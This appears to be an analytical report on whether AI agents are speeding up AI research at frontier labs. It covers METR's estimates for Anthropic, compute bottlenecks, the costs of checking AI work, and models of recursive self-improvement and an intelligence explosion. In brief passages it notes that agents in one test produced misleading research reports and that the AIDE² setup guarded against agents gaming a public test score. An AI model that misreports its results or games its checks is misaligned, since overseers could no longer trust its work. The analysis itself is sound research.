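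A single jump can also look like a lasting increase in the rate of progress. Suppose an index normally rises ten points a year, and one unusually good model adds nine more. The index rises 19 points that year, but only ten the next. Claude Mythos Preview might have been such a model. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* (2026) describes its release as more than eight months of normal progress in two. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks that the public models alone could fit a single jump followed by a return to the old rate, but that the unreleased models make this explanation untenable. Counting the newest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9, so outsiders who can test only public models would have seen a weaker acceleration.

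The baseline matters as much as the recent data. Anthropic's progress was fairly slow before late 2025, which makes what followed look faster. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would support the smaller estimate, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors', which would support the larger one.

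Developers have sped up progress before without agents doing the research. Epoch AI found an acceleration on three of four measures of capability, apparently due to reasoning models. Those models first appeared in September 2024, within METR's baseline period, so they can't easily explain a further acceleration that began a year later, though another change in training methods could.

The benchmarks are a weakness. Nearly all the tasks have clear answers, and the link between better scores and more useful models is uncertain. Some of the rise in scores may come from training aimed at this sort of test. The newest models are also close to perfect scores on many of Anthropic's benchmarks, which makes further progress hard to see and would tend to hide an acceleration.

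Even a perfect index would lag behind the research. METR noted in July that a measure like this shows faster research only after that research has produced a better model. If agents found an excellent training method in October, the October scores wouldn't reflect it.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but said this was substantially uncertain. It was more confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thought other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025.

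The interviews were inconclusive. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the faster pace. Anthropic's staff had no consensus. They reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although some saw early "signs of life". Most of the effect so far must therefore come from AI helping people.

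If models improve at twice the old pace and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, they would improve at 1.2 times the old pace without the additional AI help. That help therefore multiplies the pace by 2 divided by 1.2, or about 1.7. This is close to what Anthropic had reported. Benzinga (2026) quotes Anthropic's August risk report as finding that AI had made research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. According to Brinsa, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in the private version and considered more than two plausible. One of Anthropic's leading indicators implied 1.97, which METR thought Anthropic should have described to readers as roughly two.

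The comparison is inexact because the baselines differ. Anthropic asked how much slower its research would be with no AI. METR compared the present with a period when engineers already had chatbots and early coding agents. If those tools helped even slightly, the total speedup from AI is larger than 1.7x.

The result surprised several people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected only a 1.15 to 1.3 times speed-up this year, and that METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. The finding is harder to dismiss because the people who produced it weren't looking for it.

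### Do the figures fit together?

The formula from the start of this section also works backwards. Suppose that half of past progress came from computing power, and that this half has continued at its old rate. For models to improve twice as fast overall, progress in algorithms and data must then be three times as fast as before. Without AI's additional help, models would improve 1.2 times as fast as before, and progress in algorithms and data would be 1.4 times as fast. The additional help would therefore speed up progress in algorithms and data by a factor of about 2.1 (3 ÷ 1.4). By Greenblatt's formula, this requires a labour uplift of about four.

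If the acceleration is 1.4, the figure for models from all developers, the same steps give a labour uplift of about 2.2. Kwa's estimate of 2.5 lies between the two results. Anthropic's staff estimated a fourfold uplift in March, with weaker models, so their figure was probably too high then but may not be far off now.

The 12-fold figure is the most doubtful. It comes from informal Slack polls in which the company's employees voted with emoji about the most capable internal model, and METR gave it very little weight. But a 12-fold uplift would make progress in algorithms and data only 3.9 times as fast and overall progress 2.5 times as fast, which is within the range METR considers plausible, so the benchmark scores alone can't rule it out.

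These conversions depend on the exponent of 0.55, a guess about how much research depends on labour and how much on chips. If the right exponent were 0.3, a 12-fold uplift would make the models improve only about 1.6 times as fast.

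## Could scarce computing power or human judgement cap the speed-up?

Either could cap the speed-up, but nobody has measured at what level. Checking agents' work could also limit it, because that takes both people's time and computing power. METR saw nothing at Anthropic that seemed likely to stop the acceleration within a year, although Anthropic removed the supporting analysis from the published report.

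Greenblatt's formula for converting a labour uplift into faster research puts no cap on the speed-up. It multiplies labour and computing power together, each raised to an exponent, so in the formula enough extra agents can make up for any shortage of chips. Much of the disagreement is about whether they could do so in reality.

### Unlimited researchers and a fixed number of chips

Economists often model the problem with a formula in which research output *Y* depends on computing power for experiments, *K*, and labour, *L*, which can come from people or AI:

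*Y* = (*a*·*K*^ρ + (1 − *a*)·*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here *a* is the weight of computing power, and ρ determines how easily one input can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ), so as ρ approaches zero, the elasticity approaches 1 and the formula becomes a simple product like Greenblatt's.

With *a* at 0.5 and one unit of each input, output is 1. If *K* stays at 1 while labour grows without limit and ρ is negative, *L*^ρ shrinks towards zero and output approaches 0.5^(1/ρ). When ρ is −1 (an elasticity of 0.5), this limit is 2, so even infinitely many researchers could only double output. When ρ is −0.25 (an elasticity of 0.8), the limit is 16.

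| Elasticity | Output with 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | no cap |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 | no cap |

Any elasticity below 1 caps the speed-up, but the cap may be too high to matter for years. At an elasticity of 0.8, a thousand times as much labour gets research only about halfway to the cap.

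The caps also depend on *a*. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If companies spend on each input in proportion to what it contributes, *a* is closer to two-thirds, and the caps fall from 2 and 16 to 1.5 and about 5.

A company that doubles its computing power for experiments doubles the most it could achieve with unlimited labour. AI labour also uses computing power, since every agent runs on chips that could run an experiment instead. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists no public data on what share of their computing power companies use to run research agents.

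### Two definitions and two answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. A company that can easily replace researchers with computing power should respond by giving each remaining researcher far more of it, while the ratio should change little at a company that can't.

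They first measured computing power in the ordinary way and got an elasticity of 2.58, which means labour and chips replace each other easily and there is no cap. When they instead counted frontier experiments, which are test runs about as large as the company's biggest training runs, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

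A made-up example shows how the same history can support both answers. Wages stay the same, computing power becomes ten times cheaper, and a company gives each researcher 100 times as much of it. Since 100 is 10 squared, the elasticity is 2. But the company's largest model now also needs 100 times as much computing power, so each researcher can run the same number of full-size experiments as before, and each one costs ten times as much. The company didn't replace any of them with labour despite the higher cost, so the elasticity measured in full-size experiments is zero.

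The data can't settle which measure is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had no figures for research computing power, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing power, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of frontier experiments constant, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites another estimate for OpenAI in the same year, in which experiments took 90% of R&D computing power and final training runs took 10%, a ratio of nine to one instead of one to three. Assuming the wrong ratio would affect the elasticity only if the true ratio changed over the decade.

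The first estimate is also less secure, because it dropped to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing power differently. They describe this result as qualitatively similar, but a value below 1 implies a cap. With *a* at 0.5, that cap would be more than 300-fold, so it would make little practical difference.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu wrote with seven other economists, calls the pair's findings inconclusive. The nine economists doubt that anyone knows the right formula, because it depends on how AI researchers differ from human ones. Better data would help, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how they allocate their computing power. Those figures could replace Whitfill and Wu's weakest assumption.

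How easily research effort can substitute for computing power may vary by problem, so there may be no single elasticity. A team looking for faster kernels can test its ideas in seconds and hardly needs frontier-scale experiments, but a team trying to stop very large training runs from breaking down may need mostly those. The more the remaining progress depends on such experiments, the more tightly computing power limits the speed-up.

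### Getting more out of each experiment

People who doubt the limit reply that labour can get more out of the same computing power. Whitfill and Wu describe how researchers might design experiments more carefully, choose them better, or learn from small ones. If a test at a thousandth of full size predicts the full-size result, the same chips can run a thousand small tests instead of one full-size test. Human researchers already rely on small tests, so a constant advantage from them doesn't change whether a cap exists. Agents would raise the cap if they became better than people at extrapolating from small tests.

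Several modest improvements can combine into a large one. Suppose one in ten of a company's tested ideas works, and a quarter of its chip time goes to runs ruined by bugs. If agents eliminated the bugs, the company would get a third more useful tests. If they also picked ideas well enough that one in five worked, the number of successes would double. If they learned as much from tests half the size, the company could run twice as many, and successes would double again. The company would then have 5.3 times as many successes from the same chips. But each of these gains has a limit, since the number of bugs can't fall below zero and the share of ideas that work can't exceed 100%.

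Better algorithms also reduce the computing power that experiments need. If training a given model takes half as much, a company can test twice as many ideas on models of that quality. But Whitfill and Wu point out that the same saving applies to the company's biggest training run. If the company uses the saving to train a more ambitious model, a full-size experiment takes up as large a share of its chips as before. More efficient training therefore eases the limit on computing power only for research that doesn't need experiments at the scale of the largest models.

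It is uncertain how much research can be done with small experiments, because some innovations only help at scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* summarises the evidence from Gundlach and colleagues as showing that efficiency grows 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold at the frontier. On a logarithmic scale, the small-model gains are 44% of the frontier gains, so relying only on small experiments would slow this kind of research but not stop it.

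### Did Anthropic get round the limit by using more chips?

The acceleration at Anthropic is some evidence about the elasticity. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in its assessment of the company. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that algorithms have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for better software to make models improve twice as fast. If the elasticity were 0.5 and *a* were 0.5, no amount of labour could speed up algorithms that much with the usual supply of chips. So either labour replaces chips more easily than those values imply, or Anthropic's researchers got extra chips, or the acceleration is smaller than METR thinks.

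With an elasticity of 1 and equal weights for labour and computing power, Cotra gets a labour uplift of roughly four to nine. Hiring wouldn't easily provide that much, because ten researchers who have to coordinate are worth much less than one who works ten times as fast. Thousands of parallel agents may likewise add much less to *L* than their number suggests.

*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that Anthropic probably used more chips. When researchers become more productive, companies have a strong incentive to give them more computing power, because their extra ideas would otherwise have to wait to be tested. If labour and chips for experiments grow by the same factor, Greenblatt's exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for chips imply that labour accounts for 55% of the acceleration. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, so this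 adjustment would reduce AI's share to about 44%.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration, but that doesn't rule out faster growth in compute for experiments as a cause. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, quotes an Anthropic researcher who was "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute". Another described being able to "spam 10 ideas" and see which ones worked.

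Tadepalli's figure is based on what a sensible company would do rather than on Anthropic's actual allocation. The calculation assumes that each additional chip costs about as much as the last. If chips get much more expensive as a company buys more, it would buy fewer, and AI would deserve more of the credit. According to Barlark, the AI share returns to 80% only if the cost of additional computing power rises about 2.5-fold with every doubling.

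If Tadepalli is right, Anthropic has shown that it can buy or reallocate enough chips to keep its faster researchers busy, but not that labour can replace chips. It could keep them busy only as long as it could find more chips. Cancelling every final training run would increase the computing power for experiments by only a ninth, if those runs take 10% of R&D computing power, as in the estimate for OpenAI. The rest would have to be diverted from serving customers or bought from suppliers. Anthropic names chip fabrication, the expansion of electricity grids and the bandwidth between chips as possible limits on AI progress, though it considers a stall unlikely.

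### Is choosing the problem the part that matters?

Anthropic responds to the worry about human judgement first by arguing that most progress is incremental, with breakthroughs years apart. Genewein and colleagues likewise attribute past efficiency gains largely to the combined effect of many small changes. Gundlach and colleagues, by contrast, traced most of the gain up to 2023 to two inventions. These findings could be reconciled if small changes take up most of researchers' time while a few decisions produce most of the value. In that case, the share of research that agents can do would be a poor guide to how far they can get alone.

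Anthropic also considers the case in which Claude never acquires good research judgement. People would then spend most of their time setting directions, and Claude would do everything else. Anthropic puts setting directions at a single-digit percentage of the work. By Amdahl's law, if it took 5% of the original time, research could become at most 20 times as fast, even if everything else were instant. At 9%, the cap would be about 11 times. Both caps are well above the labour uplift of about four that METR's estimate implies under Greenblatt's formula.

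This arithmetic is probably too generous, because the decisions would become harder. Somebody who receives 20 times as many results has to read and understand them before choosing what to do next. A reader commenting on an essay about self-improvement in Interconnects, an AI newsletter, argued that cheaper computing just moves the bottleneck to the people who design experiments and combine agents' findings, because their judgement doesn't parallelize as the agents' work does.

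Testing bad ideas also wastes chip time. If one in ten of a researcher's ideas works and only one in 50 of an agent's does, the agent needs five times as much chip time per success, however fast it writes the code. That hardly matters for a kernel that takes seconds to test. For a $100,000 experiment, it raises the average cost of a success from $1 million to $5 million. Good judgement is one of the main ways labour can replace computing power, so agents without it would hit the limit on chips sooner.

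Anthropic describes large-scale research progress as mostly a function of tools and resources, which determine how many experiments a company can run and how quickly. If so, progress depends less on inspiration and more on the supply of chips, which makes scarce computing power a more pressing problem.

Patel argues that skill in AI research alone would be enough for training data too. In the public datasets from Patel's study with Han, the main improvements came from better ways to filter data and generate synthetic data, which machine learning researchers can develop without expertise in the data's subject matter. This argument works well for pre-training data but is less convincing for the tasks used in later training, where somebody has to know, for example, what a good legal brief looks like.

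Whether models will acquire the missing judgement is a separate question. In Tadepalli's model of the feedback loop, research consists of many tasks that can't easily replace one another, and people do some of them because AI can't. Running an AI model more cheaply gives a company more labour for the tasks AI can already do, but only a more capable model reduces the share left for people. People would therefore still have to choose the problems, even if a company ran thousands more copies of an agent that can't.

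Anthropic suggests that models may learn judgement as they learned to explain jokes, after a period of doing it badly. Progress on its next-step test supports this, but the agents in InnovationEval failed to invent a competitive method, which suggests that they were still far from having such judgement in the summer of 2026. Anthropic concedes that it is "genuinely unclear" whether present training methods can produce the judgement needed to choose problems.

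### The cost of checking

Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck in AI development if people can't read code as quickly as Claude writes it. An engineer who used to spend five hours a week reviewing colleagues' code would need 40 hours to review eight times as much. Anthropic has already handed part of the job to an automated Claude reviewer, which reads every proposed change. The company tested the reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai before they reached users.

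People had missed all of these bugs, so finding a third of them is a good result for a second reviewer. It is little evidence of whether Claude could be the only reviewer, because the test included no bugs that people had caught, and an automated reviewer might overlook some of those. Until somebody measures how many it overlooks, a careful company can't stop having people review code, though it could concentrate them on the changes where a bug would do the most damage.

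Research results are harder to review than code, as InnovationEval's misleading reports showed. Computers can do the checking instead, but this can use more resources than everything else combined. *The RSI Tax* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) provides the best measurements. It studied agents that try to improve themselves between tasks by changing their notes, stored skills or scaffold, but not their underlying models. The "tax" is the number of tokens spent on improvement, including attempts that the agent rejects.

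Zhang and colleagues ran several such methods with two models on 105 tasks in software repositories and 89 in a command-line terminal. Three of the methods search for improvements by proposing changes and testing them on earlier tasks. They used between 1.1 and 3.9 times as many tokens on improvement as on the tasks themselves, and most of that went to testing:

| Method | What it changes | Share of the tax spent on verification |
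|---|---|---|
| Meta-Harness | the scaffold | 74.8% |
| EvoSkill | stored skills | 78.1% |
| RRSI | the scaffold | 93.6% |

In one case, EvoSkill used 497 million tokens just to retest skill sets it already had, compared with 182 million to do all 89 terminal tasks.

Amdahl's law applies to money as well as time. Even if better models meant the rest of the process used no tokens, Meta-Harness could attempt only about a third more improvements with the same number of tokens, and RRSI 7% more. A more inventive agent would still help if a larger share of its proposals succeeded, but producing more proposals of the same quality would achieve very little.

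A much simpler agent also matched or beat the three methods on accuracy, with 66–71% fewer tokens on average. After every four tasks, it looked at its failures and revised a single note of at most 2,048 tokens, which it then used without any testing. The difference in token use is far too large to be luck, but the differences in accuracy are small. With DeepSeek's model on the repository tasks, for instance, the note-taking agent solved three more tasks out of 105 than Meta-Harness.

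The experiment doesn't show that companies should stop testing, because a bad note makes an agent fail a few tasks, whereas a bad optimiser could ruin a training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The experiment also gave the methods little time to save as many tokens as they had used. With DeepSeek's model on the terminal tasks, Meta-Harness spent 578 million tokens on improvement, then used about 340,000 fewer tokens per task than the note-taking agent. If that saving lasted, it would make up for the 578 million after about 1,700 tasks. The study stopped at 89, but a company with millions of users would get through 1,700 very quickly.

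Between 24% and 53% of the three methods' spending went on changes that the agent never used in a later task. Some waste is unavoidable in any search, but Zhang and colleagues reasonably suggest that agents should decide when an update is worth attempting and how much to test it, instead of running the whole procedure every time.

Automation also tends to go where testing takes few resources. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) presents this as a law of self-improvement: "Verification, not capability, sets the frontier." Its evidence is a correlation of −0.75 between how hard a field's results are to check, on a five-step scale, and how many self-improvement loops exist in that field. Calling this a law seems premature, because researchers may choose fields with ready-made tests. But the pattern fits the record in AI development, where agents have done best on kernels and worst on pre-training methods.

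*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* models what could happen if a company needs two kinds of algorithm and AI improves only the kind that is easy to check. If each kind accounts for half the cost and AI makes the easy-to-check kind 100 times as efficient, the whole becomes 1.98 times as efficient, and further work on that kind achieves almost nothing. The nine economists who wrote the paper call this a "growth spurt". From inside the company, it might look like the start of a lasting acceleration until the easy gains ran out.

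### METR's outlook for the next year

METR could see these limits much better than anyone else outside the companies. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. According to Barlark, METR saw no significant bottleneck in computing power for experiments over the next twelve months.

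Mowshowitz notes that the redactions covered the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers can't tell why METR expects none of them to limit the speed-up. Anthropic might have plenty of chips on order, in which case a shortage could end the acceleration. Or its agents might have learned to get more from small experiments, in which case the acceleration might continue with the chips Anthropic already has.

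The public evidence doesn't settle this either. In a July note, Whitfill and another METR researcher (2026) reviewed possible bottlenecks in data, training, running models and experiments, and didn't find the evidence for any of them "overwhelming". They concluded that they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration, which is a weaker claim than saying the bottlenecks don't exist. A year in which a company keeps adding chips is also a poor test of what would happen if it couldn't add more.

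## Would the feedback loop strengthen or fade?

The feedback loop could strengthen or fade. Most estimates put it near the point where progress would neither speed up nor slow down, with margins of error wide enough to allow both. In the most direct experiment so far, an agent produced by a self-improvement run wasn't clearly better than a human-engineered one at making the next improvement. Forecasts therefore depend heavily on forecasters' assumptions about the loop. They range from superintelligence (AI that outperforms the best people in every field) within a year to full automation around 2040.

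### Bursts, steady growth and acceleration

Suppose a company's software efficiency, meaning the useful work its AI does per unit of computing power, doubles every year. This exponential growth doesn't require feedback from AI. The company can sustain it by hiring more researchers each year to make up for ideas getting harder to find.

Now suppose AI suddenly makes every researcher twice as productive. Progress speeds up at once, but the company also uses up its easy ideas sooner. If researchers' productivity then stays at that level, the pace gradually falls back to one doubling a year. The company stays permanently ahead of where it would have been without the boost, but it no longer improves faster.

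Progress will accelerate only if the uplift grows enough as the software improves to more than offset the rising difficulty of finding further improvements. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. This could reflect a temporary burst, a faster steady pace or the start of an acceleration, and a single year of data is not enough to distinguish between them.

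### The growth model

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies a standard model of research to AI. The economist Charles Jones proposed it in 1995 to explain growth in whole economies:

growth rate of *A* = *c* · *L*^λ · *A*^(−β)

Here *A* is software efficiency, *L* is research labour and *c* is a constant. The exponent λ determines how much extra labour helps. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and at lower values researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β determines how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate unless the company adds researchers.

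Now let AI do all the research on a fixed set of chips. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so *L* is proportional to *A*. Replacing *L* with *A* in the formula, and adjusting the constant, gives

growth rate of *A* = *c* · *A*^(λ − β)

As the software improves, the growth rate rises if λ is larger than β and falls if λ is smaller. The loop therefore strengthens if the ratio *r* = λ/β, known as the returns to research, is above 1 and fades if it is below 1.

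Each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. With β at 1, the results are as follows, measured in multiples of the time that the first doubling takes:

| | *r* = 0.8 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 1.15 | 1 | 0.87 |
| Time for 10 doublings | 20.2 | 10 | 5.8 |
| Time for 20 doublings | 101 | 20 | 7.2 |
| Time for infinitely many | infinite | infinite | 7.7 |

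The last column can be understood by adding up the doubling times. If each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last, the total time is the first doubling time multiplied by 1 + 0.87 + 0.87² and so on. This sum approaches about 7.7 as the number of doublings grows, so in the model, efficiency becomes infinite after a finite time. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth, and Genewein and colleagues credit Ray Solomonoff with first discussing it for self-improving AI, in 1985.

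*r* determines whether successive doublings get shorter or longer, but not how quickly they do. If λ is 0.3 and β is 0.25, *r* is still 1.2, but each doubling takes 0.97 times as long as the last, and all the doublings together take about 29 times as long as the first, instead of 7.7 times. If the first doubling took three months, the total would be more than seven years instead of about two. So even a perfect measurement of *r* wouldn't be enough to predict when an explosion would happen.

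The model also describes a company whose research no longer needs people, and no company has reached that point. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of Anthropic's R&D work done by AI with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. The paper's 22 contributors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic. They judge that the productivity gains from AI haven't yet reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion, though newer systems are probably getting close.

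### Why no real process reaches infinity

With *r* at 1.2, β at 1 and a first doubling of three months, the 41st doubling would take less than nine hours. By then efficiency would have risen about a trillionfold. An AI researcher might well come up with an idea in nine hours, but would also have to train a model to test it, and major training runs currently take three months or more. Chan and colleagues suggest shortening the wait by continuing to improve an existing model through post-training or by making training itself more efficient, but they don't know how much either could help.

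Software efficiency must also have a limit, since no program could get the performance of a human expert out of a pocket calculator. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, assumes that *r* falls by the same amount with every doubling of efficiency until it reaches zero at that limit. Progress can then accelerate at first, but it begins to slow once *r* drops below 1, which may happen long before the limit. Genewein and colleagues similarly expect the growth curve of any finite system to bend into an S shape well before the point where the equation gives infinity.

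The limit is very uncertain. Davidson and Houlden guess that software could still improve by a factor of between a million and ten million billion after AI takes over the research. Even the lower figure is about equal to an optimistic estimate for training efficiency, since a capable model has to store a lot of information. If only a thousandfold improvement (about ten doublings) were left, an *r* that started at 1.2 would fall below 1 after two doublings.

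The feedback loop also depends on the supply of computing power for experiments. Whitfill and Wu show that if labour can't easily replace computing power, AI labour can cause an intelligence explosion only under conditions in which human researchers would eventually have caused one anyway.

### Estimating *r*

*r* is easier to measure than λ or β. If efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates, λ times the growth rate of effort must equal β times the growth rate of efficiency, or progress would speed up or slow down. So *r* is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. If a field's research effort doubles every 12 months and its efficiency doubles every 10 months, *r* is 1.2.

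Epoch AI has its best data for Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Stockfish's developers measure how much each change improves its play and publish the number of tests they run, which is a reasonable measure of effort. Epoch AI converted the gains in playing strength into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect. It estimated *r* at 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could well be above 1.

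Epoch AI's median estimates of *r* for four other fields, including computer vision and linear programming, were all above 1. Each estimate rests on a single data point, though, because Epoch AI had only an average rate of progress over several years for each field. For the American economy as a whole, *r* is only about 0.3. Software research therefore seems to yield far higher returns than most research, which is one reason to take the feedback loop seriously.

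The threshold of 1 is exact only for the efficiency of running AI, but most of the data measure something else. The computer vision estimate, for example, is of training efficiency.

Davidson and Houlden try to correct for this and other differences, starting from Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision:

| Adjustment | *r* afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point: training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
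| Better training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Post-training adds further gains | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can't try ideas on ever larger hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse as software approaches its limit | 1.2 |

Each adjustment is reasonable, but they are large compared with the gap between 1.2 and 1, and several are little more than guesses. Davidson and Houlden give *r* a range of 0.4 to 3.6. In an earlier paper, Davidson and Daniel Eth put it between 1 and 4, according to Tadepalli's comparison of the estimates.

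The adjustment for experiments is the most disputed. Davidson and Houlden reduce *r* by only a quarter, but Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, think the reduction might need to be much larger. If companies' spending reflects what each input contributes, labour accounts for only about a third of research output, so *r* has to be divided by three when only labour grows. This puts all of Ho and Whitfill's own estimates below 1. Replacing Davidson and Houlden's one-quarter reduction with division by three would lower their final figure from 1.2 to about 0.5.

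The spending shares are a weak basis for such a large correction, because they describe companies that pay human wages. Labour might contribute a very different amount once thousands of AI researchers can work on better ways to use each experiment. But ignoring the problem would be worse. A loop that looks explosive without the correction and fades with it isn't a safe basis for a forecast.

Ho and Whitfill also criticise the data behind their own estimates. For the first, they measured effort by the number of published papers, which misses ideas from other fields, such as the residual connections that language models took from computer vision. For the second, they divided an efficiency growth rate of 1.1 by a weighted average of the growth rates of OpenAI's computing power (1.3) and staff (0.85), all in logarithmic units, which gives about 0.96 before the division by three. This leaves out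 the academic research that OpenAI built on. Outside research has probably grown more slowly than the companies' own, so including it would raise *r*.

A deeper problem is that Jones wrote the model for economies where the number of researchers grows by a few per cent a year, whereas in an explosion it would grow by orders of magnitude. The formula allows an enormous number of researchers to make years of progress in five minutes, even though their experiments would still need time to run. It also treats having smarter researchers as equivalent to having more of them, but even infinitely many copies of GPT-2 wouldn't get much research done.

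### The newest estimate

Tadepalli's model addresses part of that last problem by splitting *r* in two. Efficiency returns measure how quickly AI gets cheaper to run on the tasks it can already do. Capability returns measure how quickly the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks. Both have to exceed 1, because if only efficiency improves, the human tasks remain a bottleneck, and if only capability improves, a company has to spread a fixed number of AI researchers over more and more tasks.

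For efficiency, Tadepalli estimates *r* at 1.07, with a plausible range of 0.45 to 2.52. This is the growth rate of AI efficiency (0.92, or about 2.5-fold a year) divided by the growth rate of staff at leading companies (0.86, or about 2.4-fold a year). The most relevant measure of efficiency, based on the falling prices of open models, would give an *r* of 1.36 if used alone, but it covers only a few models over a short period, so Tadepalli combines it with estimates from training, which show slower growth.

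The capability returns look much more comfortable at 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. Tadepalli estimates them from METR's time horizon. Each time the horizon doubles, models become able to do about 60% of the work still left for people. This calculation uses the lengths of 96 tasks in METR's test and assumes a model can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it. Models' poor results on METR's judgement tasks suggest that length isn't the only thing that makes research hard to automate, so the true figure may be a lot lower.

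Tadepalli then drew all the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws. Only efficiency was too slow in 37%, only capability in 7%, and both in the remaining 7%. Tadepalli says the 49% shouldn't be read as the probability of an explosion. The model leaves out computing power for experiments and training, and including it would tend to lower the figure.

| Estimate | *r* | Range | Main data |
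|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | computer chess |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | computer vision |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | language models |
| Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | computer vision, adjusted |
| Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | efficiency of language models |

Ho and Whitfill's figures are from before they divide by three. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation would affect the economy, uses 1.25 for software but allows for about tenfold uncertainty in one of the two exponents that determine this value.

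The estimates agree more closely than their ranges suggest, partly because they share data and methods. Chan and colleagues rely on Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of *r*, which run from 1.2 to 1.9. They calculate that if *r* stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times as fast within about 18 months of full automation. However, the central estimate from the field with the best data implies that the loop would fade.

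### Most of the speed-up might come at the start

Davidson and Houlden's simulation shows that an *r* slightly above 1 matters less than the word "explosion" suggests. The simulation starts when AI can replace each researcher with 30 equally capable copies that think 30 times as fast. In their simple economic model, having 30 copies makes software progress 2.8 times as fast, and the faster thinking multiplies that by 5.5, for a total speedup of about 15 times. The copies help less than the faster thinking because they partly duplicate each other's work. Davidson and Houlden lower the total to eight, mainly because weaker AI will already have found some of the easy improvements.

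They estimate that software efficiency has recently doubled about every three months, so an eightfold speed-up would produce 32 doublings in a year if the pace then stayed the same. Suppose instead that *r* starts at 1.2, the other inputs also take their middle values, and software has 40 doublings left before it reaches its limit. The doublings get shorter at first, but they start to lengthen again after about seven, and the shortest still takes 87% as long as the first. The year ends with about 25 doublings, fewer than the 32 that the initial speed-up would have produced without feedback.

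Twenty-five doublings would still be dramatic, equal to about six years of software progress at the recent rate, or three years of overall AI progress if software accounts for half of it. But nearly all of that progress comes from the initial jump when AI takes over the research. The size of that jump therefore matters at least as much for how disruptive the first year would be as whether *r* is 0.9 or 1.2.

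Across all their simulations, Davidson and Houlden find about a 60% chance that at least three years of progress would fit into one year, and about a 20% chance that at least ten would. They hold computing power constant, which makes these estimates conservative, but they also assume that nobody stops to check the work, which could make them too high.

### An agent that edits agents

None of these estimates comes from watching AI improve itself. The best experiment of that kind is AIDE², which Srikanth and colleagues built at Weco AI. In its inner loop, a research agent tries to improve the score of a given piece of code within a fixed dollar budget. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's own program. If the new version does better research than the current best one, the outer agent edits the new version next.

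The inner agents all ran on Gemini 3 Flash, a small, inexpensive model, and the outer agent ran on Claude Opus 4.7, a stronger one. The models and the budget stayed fixed, so any improvement had to come from a better scaffold.

The tests had a safeguard against cheating. The research agent saw only a public score while it worked, and the outer loop graded the finished solution on separate data that the agent never saw. This made it much harder for the agent to score well by tuning its solution to the public test.

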